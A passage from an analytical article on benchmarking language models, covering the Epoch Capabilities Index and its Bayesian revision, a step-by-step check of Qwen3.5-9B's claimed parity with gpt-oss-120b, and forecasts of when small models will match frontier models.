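| 155 | 18% | 38% | 20 | 4.4 |
| 180 | 2% | 5% | 3 | 1.7 |

On the easiest test, a developer could accurately announce that the weaker model nearly matches the stronger one. The weaker model makes more than two and a half times as many errors, but this is hard to see in a table of scores. A very hard test hides the gap just as well. If a developer chose five tests like the easiest one, all five would show near equality, and so would their average.

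Real tests differ in slope as well as difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and the ARC-AGI puzzles, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 but have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model's expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar ability better, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range of ability. Difficulty can also vary widely within a subject. In mathematics, Epoch AI lists GPT-5 mini, at its medium setting, with 78% on a mock version of AIME and 19% on the research-level problems of FrontierMath.

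Missing results do less damage to this method than to an average. Suppose that the weaker model in the illustration takes only the test of difficulty 110 and the stronger one takes that test and the one of difficulty 155. Their averages are 95% and 68%, so the weaker model appears far better. The formula puts the weaker model at

110 + ln(0.95 / 0.05) / 0.1 ≈ 139

which is nearly right. The estimate is imprecise, however, because near the top of the curve a small change in score corresponds to a large change in capability. If the model had scored 97% by luck, the formula would put it at 145.

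A developer can raise a model's ECI by tuning for the tests in it, and the effect is largest when the model has few scores. Suppose tuning raises one score from 50% to 77%, which counts as 12 points of extra capability at a slope of 0.1. The overall estimate would rise by roughly 3 points for a model with four scores, but by only about 0.6 for a model with 20. Ho and colleagues also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any questions. They combined Epoch AI's own results with outside scores that often came from different test setups.

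Some evidence suggests that the index measures more than skill at its own tests. Ho and colleagues used it to predict METR's time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. On models left out of the fit, their capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median single benchmark explained 62%. FrontierMath explained 97%, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, and a high correlation is easy to get with so few. The time horizons come mainly from software tasks, so this result supports the index as a guide to software work more than to factual knowledge.

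Small models benefit least from the method because they have the fewest results. Epoch AI prioritizes testing frontier models and calls its coverage of smaller ones "spottier". In the index's September 2026 data, Epoch AI gives Llama 3.1 8B a score of 115 with a 90% interval from 104 to 121, which is wider than the frontier's gain in a year. GPT-5.2's interval spans less than 4 points. The data include no open 7B-class model released between October 2024 and July 2026.

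### What the Bayesian revision changed

In November 2026 Epoch AI replaced the statistical methods behind the index but kept the logistic formula. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the new version gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models.

Ho and colleagues chose the single set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared errors between predicted and observed scores. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian model, which produces thousands of sets that are plausible given the scores. An AI model's ECI is its average capability across these sets, and the middle 90% of the values form its credible interval. This method replaces Epoch AI's earlier bootstrapping.

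The new version also treats errors in the scores differently. Least squares gives a 5-point miss the same weight whether the expected score is 50% or 98%. In the Bayesian model, the expected scatter around a score of μ is

2σ√(μ(1 − μ))

where σ is the scatter at 50%, estimated separately for each benchmark. If σ is 10 points, the scatter is 4.4 points at an expected score of 95% and 2.8 points at 98%. A miss near full marks therefore counts for more than before, and an erratic benchmark counts for less than a consistent one.

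In the 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues required models to have scores on at least four benchmarks. Epoch AI now has a stricter rule, requiring at least four scores between 10% and 90% after rescaling. A 7B model that gets nearly everything right on old tests and nearly everything wrong on new ones may have a dozen scores and still not qualify. That is reasonable, since such scores provide little information about where the model stands, but it increases the need for tests suited to small models.

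Comparing models directly is the most useful change for judging claims that they are equal. Each plausible set contains a capability value for every model, so a researcher can count the sets in which the small model's value is higher than the large one's. If it is higher in 400 of 4,000 sets, the probability that the small model is better is 10%. Checking whether two intervals overlap is cruder because it doesn't account for the related errors of models evaluated on the same tests.

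Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two scores therefore have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

### One ability or several

Every version of the ECI is based on the assumption that a single number can describe what a model can do. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is not strictly true, but defend it as a simple approximation that predicts most scores well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the index explained 81% of the variation on average.

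A single number works when abilities rise together. If every model that is better at mathematics also knows more facts, it doesn't matter much which of the two a test measures. The method has trouble with a model whose profile is unusual. Suppose a small model has an ability of 150 in mathematics but only 120 in factual recall, and takes equal numbers of tests in both subjects. With slopes of 0.1, the least-squares fit gives it 135, which describes neither ability:

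| Kind of test | Difficulty | Predicted from 135 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 145 | 27% | 62% |
| Factual recall | 125 | 73% | 38% |

The mix of tests then determines the ranking. If eight of every ten tests were in mathematics, the same model would score about 148, and if eight were factual, about 122. A rival with an ability of 140 in both subjects would rank below it in the mathematical suite and far above it in the factual one. Distillation tends to produce small models with this imbalance, because it transfers methods of reasoning much better than facts. The index could therefore fit hundreds of models well overall and still fit small distilled ones poorly.

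Large models deviate modestly from the scores that their overall capability predicts. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test with images, Gemini models tended to beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. Ho and colleagues also cite Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who analyzed nearly the same data and found that two patterns explained most of the differences between models. One was general capability, and the other, which he named "Claudiness", combined strong programming with weak vision and mathematics.

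Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. According to its *Alexander Barry* page, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher in software engineering, at 167. A gap of 3 or 4 points between a model's overall and subject scores corresponds to about three months of frontier progress. That is too small to overturn a claim that a model is two years behind, but large enough to change which of two closely matched models is ahead.

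*Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) describes language models by a few abilities extracted from standard benchmark scores, and relates these abilities to the computation used in training. Model families differed in how efficiently they turned computation into ability. This approach can describe a model that is good at mathematics and poor at facts, which the ECI cannot. However, the ECI makes no assumption about training computation, so it can include closed models whose developers keep that figure secret.

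Estimating several abilities for each model also takes more data. Four abilities require at least four informative scores, and checking the estimates requires more. Different sets of abilities can often explain the same scores equally well, so researchers have to add assumptions to choose between them, such as that a new release in a model family is usually better than the last. Four-fifths of the possible scores are missing from Ho and colleagues' data, and small models are missing more than most, so separate scores for a few clearly defined skills are safer for now.

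### A suite that is fair to small models

A suite for comparing small and large models needs tests on which both score between about 10% and 90%. When the gap between the models is wide, no single level of difficulty will do this, so each subject should have easy, medium and hard questions. Many recent suites concentrate on problems at the limit of the best models' abilities. A 7B model scores close to zero on them, which is accurate but doesn't distinguish a good small model from a bad one. Older suites are too easy, so the small model looks equal to the large one.

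A benchmark suite should cover the known weaknesses of small models as well as their strengths. At a minimum, it should test reasoning with checkable answers, programming, factual recall both with and without a search tool, and long tasks with many steps. Evaluators should report results for each subject separately and fix the weights of any overall score before running the first model. Some of the questions should be unpublished. People who intend to use a compressed 4-bit copy at home should test that copy.

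With more questions, the suite can detect smaller differences between models. Under Miller's assumptions, with 400 questions in each of five subjects and one answer per question, the smallest difference it would reliably detect is about 4 points overall and 9 points within a subject. Adding new questions helps more than repeating the same ones. If each model can give only 2,000 answers, the smallest detectable difference is 4.0 points with 2,000 different questions and 5.1 points with 500 questions answered four times each. Repeats make sense when questions are scarce, as on AIME.

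The computation that long tasks require seriously limits how many can be run. Answering 2,000 questions at 8,000 tokens each takes 16 million tokens, or 3.7 days on a laptop that generates 50 tokens a second. An agent task may use many times more tokens than one of these answers. If the budget allows only 50 agent tasks, the smallest detectable difference is about 26 points, or 16 points with four attempts at each task. Evidence about small models on long tasks will remain weak until somebody pays to run more of these tasks.

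The tester must also decide whether to give the models equal limits on tokens or on computation. A dense 70B model uses almost nine times as much computation per token as a dense 8B model, so with equal computation the small model could write about nine times as much or make about nine attempts. A token limit is suited to testing what each model can do in a single answer of a given length, while a computation limit is suited to testing which model makes better use of the same hardware. Very low token limits also put reasoning models at a disadvantage. The most informative report would give scores at several limits, such as 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, along with the number of tokens each model used and the time it took.

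Some tasks should come from the work that people want the model to do, because even a precise relative score can't show whether a model is good enough for a job. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

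## A 9B model's claim judged step by step

Qwen3.5-9B, the model that VentureBeat reported as beating OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, is a good case on which to try these methods. In its model card of March 2026, Qwen gives scores for both models on 22 text benchmarks, and other groups have since tested the 9B model themselves. Here are ten of the 22, in percent:

| Test | Subject | Qwen3.5-9B | gpt-oss-120b | Difference |
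|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 81.7 | 80.1 | +1.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic subjects | 82.5 | 80.8 | +1.7 |
| MMMLU | Academic subjects in many languages | 81.2 | 78.2 | +3.0 |
| LongBench v2 | Long documents | 55.2 | 48.2 | +7.0 |
| MultiChallenge | Long conversations | 54.5 | 45.3 | +9.2 |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 64.5 | 69.0 | −4.5 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | Mathematics contest | 83.2 | 90.0 | −6.8 |
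| HMMT, November 2025 | Mathematics contest | 82.9 | 90.0 | −7.1 |
| OJBench | Programming | 29.2 | 41.5 | −12.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming | 65.6 | 82.7 | −17.1 |

Across all 22 tests, the 9B model leads on 14 and is ahead by an average of 0.6 points. The average is close to zero because large gains and large losses cancel out. The 9B model won both long-document tests by an average of almost 10 points and lost all four tests of contest mathematics and programming by an average of 11. Four of its 14 wins are on versions of the same exam, MMLU.

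Press reports included less of this detail. *We installed Alibaba's 9-billion-parameter qwen3.5-9b AI on a USB hard drive* (Buntz, 2026) reprinted six rows of the table, all wins for the 9B model. ASCII.jp mentioned the loss on HMMT but wrongly credited the 9B model with a 13-point win over OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on MMMU-Pro, a test with images. The losing score in Qwen's table belongs to GPT-5 nano, and gpt-oss-120b cannot process images.

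### Who ran the tests, and with what settings

Qwen does not say how it obtained the scores for OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives gpt-oss-120b 80.1% on GPQA Diamond at high reasoning effort, 73.1% at medium and 67.1% at low. Qwen also reports 80.1%, and its figure for gpt-oss-20b matches the card too, so Qwen probably copied both. Using the high-effort score was fair to OpenAI, since the 9B model would have led by almost 9 points against the medium-effort score. But Qwen's and OpenAI's scores therefore probably come from different harnesses.

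Qwen reports an MMMLU score of 78.2% for gpt-oss-120b, while OpenAI reports 81.3% at high effort. The companies may have tested different languages or used different prompts. The 9B model leads by 3 points if one uses Qwen's figure but trails by 0.1 points if one uses OpenAI's, so its advantage in multilingual knowledge, one of the strengths VentureBeat singled out, depends on the choice of figure.

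The 9B model also has to generate a lot of text to reach its scores. Qwen recommends allowing 32,768 output tokens for most questions and 81,920 for contest problems. On a laptop that generates 50 tokens a second, using the full allowance would take 11 minutes for an ordinary question and 27 for a contest problem. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) reports that the 9B model used about 260 million output tokens to complete the company's index, compared with 98 million for Qwen's 27B model and 57 million for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a frontier model.

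The 9B model also needs nearly twice as much computation per token as gpt-oss-120b. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), a medical study that includes both models, lists 5.1 billion active parameters for gpt-oss-120b, whereas the 9B model is dense and uses all of its parameters for every token.

### Whether the differences exceed the noise

On GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, a lead of 1.6 points is about three questions. Treating the two scores as independent, its standard error is

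√((0.817 × 0.183 + 0.801 × 0.199) / 198) ≈ 0.039, or 3.9 points

The 95% interval runs from about −6 to +9 points, so the result fits a modest lead for either model.

MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so the standard error is only 0.5 points. Luck in the choice of questions is therefore unlikely to explain the 1.7-point lead on that test. A difference in harness could still explain it, because changing only the harness often moves a score by a point or two.

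The same caution applies to the 9B model's losses. Each HMMT contest has 30 problems, and the standard error is about 6 points even for the two combined, so the 7-point deficit could also be luck. The November contest took place after gpt-oss-120b was released and only four months before the 9B model was, yet both models scored almost the same on it as on the February contest. That is mild evidence that their scores do not depend on memorised problems.

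The 9B model's 17-point deficit in programming is much harder to dismiss as noise. Even if Qwen used only 150 LiveCodeBench problems, the standard error would be about 5 points.

### How far the rival was from the frontier

In the May 2026 edition of its index, Epoch AI gives gpt-oss-120b an ECI of 140.8, with an interval from 135.3 to 148.0. GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released three days after the 9B model, scores 157.7. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, that 17-point gap equals more than 14 months of progress. OpenAI's o3-mini had reached 141.6 in January 2025, 13 months before the 9B model came out.

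gpt-oss-120b was a weaker rival than its name suggests. The model closest to it on the index is GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, which scores 141.0. So a 9B model that fully equalled gpt-oss-120b would have matched a closed model that OpenAI already sold as its lightest.

Tunguz compared the 9B model with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, which has an ECI of 144.7. One Qwen3.5 model, Flash, does reach that level with an ECI of 144.9, but it has 35 billion parameters. Epoch AI's data contain no ECI for the 9B model.

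### What is missing from the table

Qwen's table has no tests of factual recall, repairs to real software (such as SWE-bench Verified) or work in a command-line terminal. It has four tests of agent tasks, but the cells for gpt-oss-120b are blank. Qwen could have compared its model with gpt-oss-120b on SWE-bench Verified, because OpenAI had published a score of 62.4% seven months earlier.

Oddly, Qwen's 4B model scored slightly higher than its 9B model on one agent test, the customer-service test τ²-bench (79.9% against 79.1%). On BFCL-V4, which tests the use of software functions, the 9B model led by 16 points. Either τ²-bench no longer separates these models well or their training prepared both for this kind of task.

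### What independent tests found

Artificial Analysis ran several of the same benchmarks, and Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 9B (Reasoning)* (2026) republished most of the results. It lists the GPQA score as 806%, an obvious typo for 80.6%. The MMMU-Pro result comes from Artificial Analysis' report.

| Test | Qwen's figure | Artificial Analysis' figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 81.7 | 80.6 |
| MMMU-Pro | 70.1 | 69.2 |
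| IFBench | 64.5 | 66.7 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 63.0 | 59 |
| τ²-bench | 79.1 | 86.8 |

Artificial Analysis largely reproduced Qwen's scores. Its figures were lower on three tests and higher on two, and the largest difference was on τ²-bench, where it scored the model higher than Qwen did. That test has several sets of tasks, and the two groups may have used different ones. The agreement makes it unlikely that Qwen's scores came from a lucky run or a test setup that inflated them. It can't rule out contamination, because both groups used the same questions on the other tests.

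On Humanity's Last Exam, the 9B model scored 13.3%, close to the 14.9% that OpenAI reports for gpt-oss-120b without tools. The 9B model scored 25.3 on Artificial Analysis' coding index. LLMBase's *gpt-oss-120b (high) vs. Qwen3.5 4B (Reasoning)* lists a coding index of 28.6 for gpt-oss-120b without a source. If both numbers come from the same index, the larger model is again ahead, though by much less than on LiveCodeBench.

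On version 4.0 of the overall index, the 9B model scored 32 at its release, twice the 16 scored by Falcon-H1R-7B, the best model with under 10 billion parameters from any other developer. But Qwen's 27B model scored 42 and the leaders 57. On a later, harder version, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Terra vs Qwen3.5 9B* reports a best score of 13 for the 9B model, with its reasoning switched off, and 42 for GPT-5.6 Terra, a closed OpenAI model. At their cheapest settings, GPT-5.6 Terra also cost less per task, $0.14 against $0.21 for the 9B model.

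Factual recall is the clearest weakness. On AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis scores from −100 to 100, the 9B model scored −56; GPT-5 had scored −10. The 9B model answered 14.7% of the questions correctly, and on 82% of the rest it gave a wrong answer instead of declining, or about 15 right, 70 wrong and 15 declined out of every 100. Qwen's 4B model answered 12.8% correctly, so more than doubling the size added only about 2 percentage points.

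A search tool closes part of this gap. *SimpleWikiSearch* (2026) gave models an offline copy of Wikipedia to search and compared the 9B model with GPT-5.4, a frontier model from the same month, on samples of 300 questions. With a language model marking the answers, the results were:

| Question set | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2Wiki | 89.7 | 90.3 |
| HotpotQA | 73.0 | 87.7 |
| MuSiQue | 43.7 | 58.3 |

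All three sets require a model to combine facts from more than one article. The 9B model matched GPT-5.4 on the set where both did best but trailed by almost 15 points on the other two, far more than chance would explain. It trailed by 9 to 27 points on three further sets. A developer could truthfully report only the first row as parity with the frontier.

Results from medicine point the same way but are less specific. Nananukul and Kejriwal compared a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers, using the 9B model as Qwen's smaller one. The smaller models trailed by 8.7 points on 3,076 exam questions. They scored 12.3 points lower on MedBullets, a newer set of clinical cases, than on the US licensing exam, while the larger models scored 7.7 points lower. The smaller group also includes a 2024 Llama model and a DeepSeek model with 284 billion parameters, so its average is only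 a rough guide to the 9B model. The researchers also ran every model at temperature 0, although Qwen recommends 1.0 for the 9B model when it reasons.

Qwen3.5-9B came first on every benchmark when *JudgeArena* (2026) used Gemma 4 31B to judge the replies of eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters. Six of the other seven were fully open research models, which may not be the strongest competition.

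Buntz's trial on a MacBook showed behaviour that none of these scores measure. The model told him that Google had trained it, but identified itself correctly through a different interface. Asked whether Taiwan or mainland China produces better oolong tea, it reasoned for 41 seconds and answered that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. It also read the technical files of a project in which living neurons learn to play a video game, and found an unusual training setting and the reason for it. One user's afternoon of testing can't show how often the model makes such errors or succeeds at such tasks.

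### The part of the claim that survives

Qwen3.5-9B roughly equals gpt-oss-120b on multiple-choice questions about science and academic subjects, and it is probably better with long documents. It is clearly worse at short programming problems and perhaps at contest mathematics. Those results are impressive to someone choosing a model to download, since Qwen3.5-9B has a twelfth of the parameters. But gpt-oss-120b was more than a year behind the frontier, so the comparison doesn't show that Qwen3.5-9B had caught up with the frontier.

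The claim that the model runs on a laptop also holds, partly because of its design. Only 8 of its 32 layers keep a cache that grows with the text. From Qwen's specification, each token adds

8 layers × 2 × 4 heads × 256 numbers × 2 bytes = 32,768 bytes

where the factor of 2 covers the two kinds of value that each head stores. Qwen recommends room for at least 128,000 tokens, which comes to about 4.2 GB. Artificial Analysis puts the weights at roughly 6 GB in 4-bit form, so the total is a little over 10 GB before overhead. That supports ASCII.jp's statement that the model runs on a Mac with 16 GB of memory.

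Someone running such a copy may not get the scores in the table. As of March, Qwen had not released its own 4-bit version, and ASCII.jp warned that local versions, especially files in the compressed GGUF format, can be unstable. The model is also slow to start answering, even on commercial servers, where it takes about 41 seconds, compared with a median of 4.6 seconds for similar open models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 9B (Reasoning) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*.

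### A checklist for the next announcement

| Check | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Look up the rival's scores in its own developer's report. | Taking a difference between harnesses for a difference between models, as may have happened on MMMLU |
| Find the reasoning effort and the number of tokens used. | Assuming that equal scores mean equal speed or cost |
| Divide each lead by its standard error. | Treating three GPQA questions as a victory |
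| Read every row and group the rows by subject. | Missing a 17-point loss in programming behind an average of +0.6 |
| Date the first closed model that was as good as the rival. | Mistaking a model from the previous year's level for the frontier |
| List the abilities without a score and look for outside tests. | Assuming that a model good at science questions also knows facts |
| Try the compressed copy on real work. | Expecting a laptop to reproduce scores measured on the full model |

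To show that the 9B model matched the frontier in March 2026, an independent tester would have had to run it and GPT-5.4 on the same unpublished questions, with stated token limits and about 1,800 questions in each of three subjects: reasoning, programming and factual recall. The 95% interval for the difference in scores would have had to stay within 3 points of zero in every subject. A wider interval would have to be acceptable for long agent tasks, which cost too much to run in such numbers. On existing tests, the 9B model would have had to score about 57 instead of 32 on the Artificial Analysis index, and match GPT-5.4 on MuSiQue as well as on 2Wiki.

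## Forecasting when a small model will match today's frontier

Forecasts of when a 7B-class model will match today's frontier extend a past trend in efficiency. The parameters needed for a given ability, the computation needed to train a model that has it, and the price of using such a model have all fallen quickly, but at different rates and for different reasons. The forecast date therefore depends on which trend the forecaster extends.

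### The Densing Law

The trend most often cited for parameters is the "Densing Law". Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

The effective parameters are the size at which a model from a standard reference series would get the same benchmark scores. If a 7B model does as well as a 14B reference model would, its density is 2. To find the effective size, the researchers:

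1. trained six reference models with 5 million to 800 million parameters and measured their loss on correct answers to the test questions;
2. fitted the formula L = aN^−α + bD^−β, where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens;
3. fitted an S-shaped curve that turns the loss into a test score, using larger models as well, because most of the tiny ones only guess;
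4. worked backwards from a model's score to the size of a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens.

They applied this to 29 open base models, meaning models without later chat or reasoning training. The scores came from five tests: MMLU, BBH (logic problems), MATH, and two sets of short programming exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. Meta's first LLaMA models, from February 2023, had densities below 0.1, while Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3. The logarithm of the record density rose by 0.0073 a day, so the record doubled every

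ln 2 / 0.0073 ≈ 95 days

The preprint estimates a doubling time of 3.3 months. The 2025 journal version covers 51 models released up to April of that year. It puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls about elevenfold each year.

The trend is real on these five tests, but there are several reasons not to extend it to the frontier. The tests are old and public, and Xiao and colleagues mostly used scores from the developers' own reports. They acknowledge that some developers trained on test-like material. Constant score inflation would not change the doubling time, but inflation that grew over the years would make density appear to rise faster than it did, and fitting the trend to record holders selects the most inflated scores. The team also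 develops the MiniCPM models, which are among the densest in its data.

The reference scale is also a problem because, in the formula, a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens can never get its loss below bD^−β, however large it is. A small model trained on 15 trillion tokens may do better than that, and then it has no effective size. Just above that limit, a slightly better score corresponds to an enormous increase in effective size. If density has kept doubling every 3.5 months since the preprint appeared in December 2024, the record density is now about 350. A 7B model at that density would equal a reference model of about 2.4 trillion parameters, 3,000 times the size of the largest one the team trained.

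Factual knowledge does not follow the law. Bojie Li calculated that if it did, open models of a fixed size should have gained about 1.3 points a month on his factual questions, but they gained 0.13. He revised his scoring after outside critics found that it did not match his description, and the result for open models still held.

The two rates lead to very different dates. His fitted line gives a 7B model 38% on these questions, and GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%. A 7B model would close that gap in about three years at the Densing Law's pace. At the measured pace it would take almost 29 years, or about 11 at the top of that rate's confidence interval. A 29-year extrapolation is too long to take literally, but a forecast based on the Densing Law clearly can't include factual recall.

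### Training compute and price

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has its own trend. Ho and colleagues estimated it from the capability scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, using

C = k ln F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute and b is the quality of the training methods. They took k from three families of Llama models, because models in one family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

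e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The factor is very uncertain. It is 5 using k from the first Llama family, 4 using k from the second, and about 20 using k from Llama 3.1. The full range is 1 (no progress) to 50.

A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, argued that the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. For each of a series of score levels on the Artificial Analysis index, the researcher tracked the least compute that any model had needed to reach it between 2023 and 2025. The median fall across the levels was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the researcher's confidence in each level was 57-fold.

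In the comments, a critic objected that the result depended on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers had used unusually large amounts of compute for the ability they got. The researcher reran the analysis without them. The average dropped to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic's other objection is harder to answer. Yearly factors for individual levels ranged from 2 to 30,000, so the method is very sensitive to which models are in the data. Both agreed that an older estimate of 3, which covered only the first stage of training, was too low. For the year to September 2026, the researcher expected a 20-fold fall and the critic about 13-fold, a small difference compared with the uncertainty each stated.

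The two analyses also treat distillation differently. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled, because the compute of the final training run doesn't include the teacher's compute. The MIRI researcher kept them in. Including them is better for questions about diffusion, since a company can copy an ability without repeating the work of discovering it. But a rate that includes distilled models may depend on continued access to good teachers. The choice may not explain much of the gap between the two estimates, because Ho and colleagues got similar results when they included distilled models.

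By some measures, price has fallen fastest. In December 2022, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens. By August 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which performed better, cost $0.075, or 267 times less. Xiao and colleagues estimate that the price halved every 2.6 months.

| Quantity | Source | Fall per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Densing Law, journal version | 11-fold | 3.5 months |
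| Training compute | Ho and colleagues | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) | 4.6 months |
| Training compute | MIRI researcher | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 3 months |
| Price per token at GPT-3.5's level | Xiao and colleagues | about 25-fold | 2.6 months |

A forecaster can't substitute one of these rates for another. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Meta trained its first LLaMA models on up to 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, so a model of a given size became much better but took almost 11 times as much compute to train. Density rose because Meta used more compute per parameter. Prices also reflect better chips, better serving software and competition between companies, so a service can become cheaper without its model becoming smaller.

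### From a trillion parameters to 7 billion

If a frontier model has 1 trillion parameters, a 7B model has to do the same work with 143 times fewer. The number of halvings is

log₂(1,000 / 7) ≈ 7.2

At 3.5 months each, that takes 25 months, from December 2026 to January 2029. At 12 months each, it takes 86 months, until February 2034. The table gives the waiting time in months for other starting sizes.

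| Assumed size of the frontier model | Halvings to 7B | 3.5 months each | 6 months each | 12 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 billion | 6.2 | 22 | 37 | 74 |
| 1 trillion | 7.2 | 25 | 43 | 86 |
| 2.8 trillion (as large as Kimi K3) | 8.6 | 30 | 52 | 104 |
| 5 trillion | 9.5 | 33 | 57 | 114 |

Closed developers do not disclose their models' sizes, so the trillion-parameter figure is an assumption. Bojie Li built his factual test partly to estimate these sizes from outside, and his 90% interval extends by a factor of about 3.2 in either direction. An error that large adds or removes 1.7 halvings, which take six months if the halving time is 3.5 months and 20 months if it is 12. The halving time matters more, since raising it from 3.5 months to 12 delays the forecast date for a trillion-parameter model by five years.

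The forecast also depends on the size of the small model. A 40B model, about the largest that fits on an RTX 5090, is 4.6 halvings from a trillion parameters. At the fast pace, those halvings take 16 months, nine months less than for a 7B model.

This calculation also assumes that the frontier model is as dense as the best small models of its day, which probably makes the forecast too pessimistic for some large models. Xiao and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-405B was far from the densest model of its time, because developers can rarely afford to train the largest models for as long as would be ideal. If a frontier model has half the record density, the small model needs one fewer halving to match it.

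This may explain why some pairs of models imply a faster pace than the law. Gemma 3 27B passed Llama 3.1-405B on Epoch AI's index about eight months after the larger model came out. That is a 15-fold reduction in parameters, or one halving every two months. Gemma 4 E4B, with 8 billion parameters, came within a point of Qwen3-235B on the Artificial Analysis index after 11 months, or 2.3 months per halving. Both results come from broad indices, so they are better evidence than a win on one test. But pairs chosen after the fact will tend to show fast progress, because they leave out the large models that no small one has matched yet.

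The 12-month figure is an assumption, not a rate measured on any benchmark. It represents a pace less than a third as fast as the law's. Progress could slow that much if the methods that worked up to 2025 stop producing gains or do not carry over to harder tasks.

### Two forecasts with dates

In *The Desktop Frontier*, a conference talk, Osman (2026) predicted that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 within about 18 months, by late 2027. He called this forecast, which he based on the Densing Law, conservative. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters. Matching it with 40 billion would take 4.2 halvings of the parameter count, or 15 months at the law's pace, and matching it with 27 billion would take 4.8 halvings, or 17 months. The forecast leaves one to three months to spare. If each halving took six months instead, the wait would be 25 to 29 months.

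Osman's date looks more cautious when compared with the measured lags. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable as GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025. If Osman is right, models that run on gaming cards will reach that level two years after the frontier did. Models of that size have mostly trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months on standard tests, so a two-year lag would be unusually long unless the comparison includes long agent tasks, where there is much less evidence about small models.

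Osman's supporting examples are weak. He says he predicted in December that a single workstation card would soon run a model as good as Claude Opus 4.5, and that this had happened by March, but he names no test. He also says that the dense Qwen3.6-27B beats Qwen3.5-397B, which has almost 15 times as many parameters and came out only two or three months earlier. In Qwen's own results, the smaller model is ahead on some coding tests but behind on several tests of knowledge and reasoning. Osman runs a company that helps people use models on their own hardware.

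The date predicted by the other forecast has already passed. Dborin (2026) made the forecast half in jest, about six months ahead, in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. The lag between the best open and closed models on the Artificial Analysis index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. He fitted a straight line to that lag, and the line reached zero on 3 December 2026. The forecast was about open models of any size, but it shows what can go wrong when extending any trend.

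The lag did not reach zero. On the day itself, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the current version of the Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. Dborin used a different version of the index, but an 18-point gap is too wide for that difference to explain.

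The gap is smaller in public votes on general chat. ITHome reported that in the last week of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the Arena site with a rating of 1,527, while the highest-ranked Chinese model, Kimi K3, had 1,488. Under the usual rating formula, voters would prefer Gemini to Kimi about 56% of the time. In the separate ranking for building web pages, Claude Fable 5.2 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 139 points, so voters would prefer Claude about 69% of the time.

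Dborin had shown in the same article why his line was unreliable. He repeated the calculation on 18 benchmarks, all run by Artificial Analysis. The average lag was just under five months and had hardly changed over the whole period, and this flat average turned out to be a better forecast than the line. On the coding index the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while on most of the other tests it had grown moderately. So the gap on the headline index was closing mainly because open models had improved at coding.

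Forecasts for small models have the same weakness. Extending the trend for mathematics or short programs gives an early date, but a 7B model may never match today's frontier on a suite with many factual questions.

### Efficiency also helps the leaders

Even if we correctly forecast when small models will match today's frontier, we still won't know when they will catch up with the newest frontier models. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this with two effects. The access effect is that better algorithms and cheaper chips reduce the investment needed for a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that the same improvements let any developer, rich or poor, reach a higher level on the same budget.

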